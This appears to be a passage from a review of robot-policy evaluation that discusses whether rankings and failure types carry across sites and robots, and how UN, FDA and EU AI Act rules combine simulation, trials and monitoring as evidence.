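A ranking of policies might carry over to new settings better than their success rates do, since a dark room or a slippery table hurts every policy. The best evidence for this comes from *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). Evaluators at seven universities and research institutes, all using the same type of robot arm, chose their own tasks and surroundings. For each task they ran two policies one after the other, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The team pooled 612 such comparisons of seven policies into one ranking.

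To check the pooled ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The pooled ranking matched the ranking from all these attempts more closely than a conventional test did, in which each policy made 44 attempts across 17 fixed tasks. Variety mattered more than standardisation, as the formula for scenes would predict. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because its 612 comparisons are part of the 4,284 attempts and share their tasks and rooms, while the conventional test took place elsewhere. The evaluators never repeated one fixed test at several sites, so the study cannot show whether one site's ranking would hold at another.

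A much larger project found that the ranking of policies changes with the type of robot. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, between 17 September and 28 October 2026. In a separate part of the study, five policies learned 20 tasks on four types of robot, from 100 demonstrations per task. The researchers compared the rankings from the four robot types using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, and got 0.24. Four unrelated rankings average 0.25, so the agreement between robot types was no better than chance.

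Some results did carry over. π0.5 came second on the small SO-101 arm and first on both the larger single arm and the two-armed robot. But GR00T N1.7, which won on the SO-101 with 82%, scored only 42% on the larger arm, and the team stopped one of its tasks on the two-armed robot for safety. Each robot type also had its own five tasks, so the results don't show whether the robot or the task caused the changes.

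Keeping the arm the same is not enough either. Three research groups have tested the same three policies on real SO-101 arms:

| Test on a real SO-101 arm | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok: 45 layouts, after training on simulated demonstrations | 24% | 18% | 16% |
| Huang and colleagues: tasks from training | 42% | 53% | 39% |
| Huang and colleagues: new colours and instructions | 35% | 39% | 47% |
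| Nguyen and colleagues: five tasks, after 100 real demonstrations of each | 82% | 78% | 59% |

MolmoAct2 came last in three of the four tests and first in the other. Its success rate ranged from 16% to 59%, and GR00T N1.7's from 24% to 82%. Some of the changes in ranking are small enough to be chance, but the differences in success rates are too large for that. The groups differed in their tasks, objects and demonstrations, and any of these could matter more than the location. A published ranking is therefore evidence about a policy together with its training recipe, and a team that plans to train the policy differently should run its own comparison.

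### Whether kinds of failure carry

Findings about which tasks a system does badly seem to carry further. At both of Huang and colleagues' sites, all four policies folded the towel in at least 60% of attempts, and none pressed a button the requested number of times in more than 27%. Policies with no memory of their past actions will miscount at any site. Likewise, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in both Atlanta and Austin.

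Hickok found a similar pattern between two settings that differed more, by training one version of GR00T on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then testing each in the setting it was trained in. With familiar objects, most failures on the spatial tasks were placement errors, 69% on the real arm and 62% in simulation. With unfamiliar kinds of objects, most came from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it. But when the same case failed in both settings, the type of failure matched only 47% of the time. An engineer can use the pattern to decide what to work on, but not to predict what will happen in a given attempt.

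Nguyen and colleagues found that some difficulties are common to all policies and others are specific to one. When five policies on the SO-101 arm had to put a cube in a drawer, each failed to grasp and lift the cube in between 12% and 48% of attempts. When the task was to close a laptop, one policy touched the lid and pushed it down in all 25 attempts but got it halfway closed only once, while MolmoAct2 nearly closed it 24 times and fully closed it 7 times.

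Across the 124 sites, the success rate fell from 31% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4% on tasks they rated 9 or 10. People's sense of what is difficult for a robot therefore appears to apply widely. But the evaluators recorded the ratings along with the results, so seeing a robot fail may have led them to rate a task as harder.

A trial at one site is useful to developers mainly for finding causes of failure, which can then become test cases elsewhere. For example, mirrors and televisions confused the household robot's depth sensor, and any home may contain them. How often they cause a failure depends on how many mirrors a home has, so a new trial would have to measure the failure rate.

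### How regulators combine the evidence

Proving a low rate of fatal accidents before release would take more physical trials than any regulator could demand, so the rules require several kinds of weaker evidence together.

The United Nations rules for automated driving grew out of what UN experts call a multi-pillar approach, which adds an audit and a safety case to simulation, track tests, road trials and monitoring. Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety, including how it looks for hazards and controls software changes. The safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer can use simulation to cover many scenarios, but must first show that the simulator agrees well enough with physical tests.

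By the rule of three, there are too few track and road tests to establish a failure rate, so they are mainly useful for exposing gross faults and checking the simulator. The audit assesses whether the company will test the next release as carefully as this one, which no single test can show. Waymo's school bus fault came with a later release. Only monitoring covers enough miles to measure rare events, but it puts the public at risk.

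The manufacturer must also define the conditions the system is designed for, such as types of road, weather and region, and the evidence applies only to those. This is a sensible way to limit how far trial results carry, but a regulator still has to judge whether two cities within the same definition are alike. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect about half a year after the vote, so the first approvals are unlikely before 2027. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards, through investigations and recalls.

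American guidance on medical devices deals more directly with how far to trust a simulation. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, final since November 2023, recommends that a company work through these steps:

1. State the question that the evidence must answer.
2. Define the model's context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will accompany it.
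3. Assess the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much it influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do.
4. Set the standard of accuracy according to that risk, then gather evidence, such as comparisons with bench tests or patients.

The FDA's 2008 acceptance of the insulin simulator fits this scheme, although it came 15 years earlier. The simulator had great influence because it replaced animal trials, but an error would have had limited consequences, since the next step was a small hospital trial with staff at the bedside. Using the same simulator to approve a pump for home use would be a different context and would need much stronger evidence.

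The guidance is not binding. It covers models built from physical or physiological equations and leaves out stand-alone machine-learning models, so it would not directly apply to the video models that some roboticists use as simulators.

The European Union's AI Act has provisions on real-world testing that mainly protect the people involved. Article 60, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions before release. The Act lists the uses this covers, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The company must submit a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan is approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time.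 Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum number of participants or sites for a real-world test, and a company may release a system without one. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, but it lets the developers choose the thresholds. It also requires their data to reflect the place and setting where the system will work, as far as the system's purpose requires. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements until December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

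The Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle law, and Article 60 as originally passed does not cover medical devices, which have their own rules on clinical trials. The Commission's 2025 proposal would extend the article to medical devices. Running a shop with an AI agent is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a company could open such a shop to the public without a testing plan, although the Act's general duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system would still apply.
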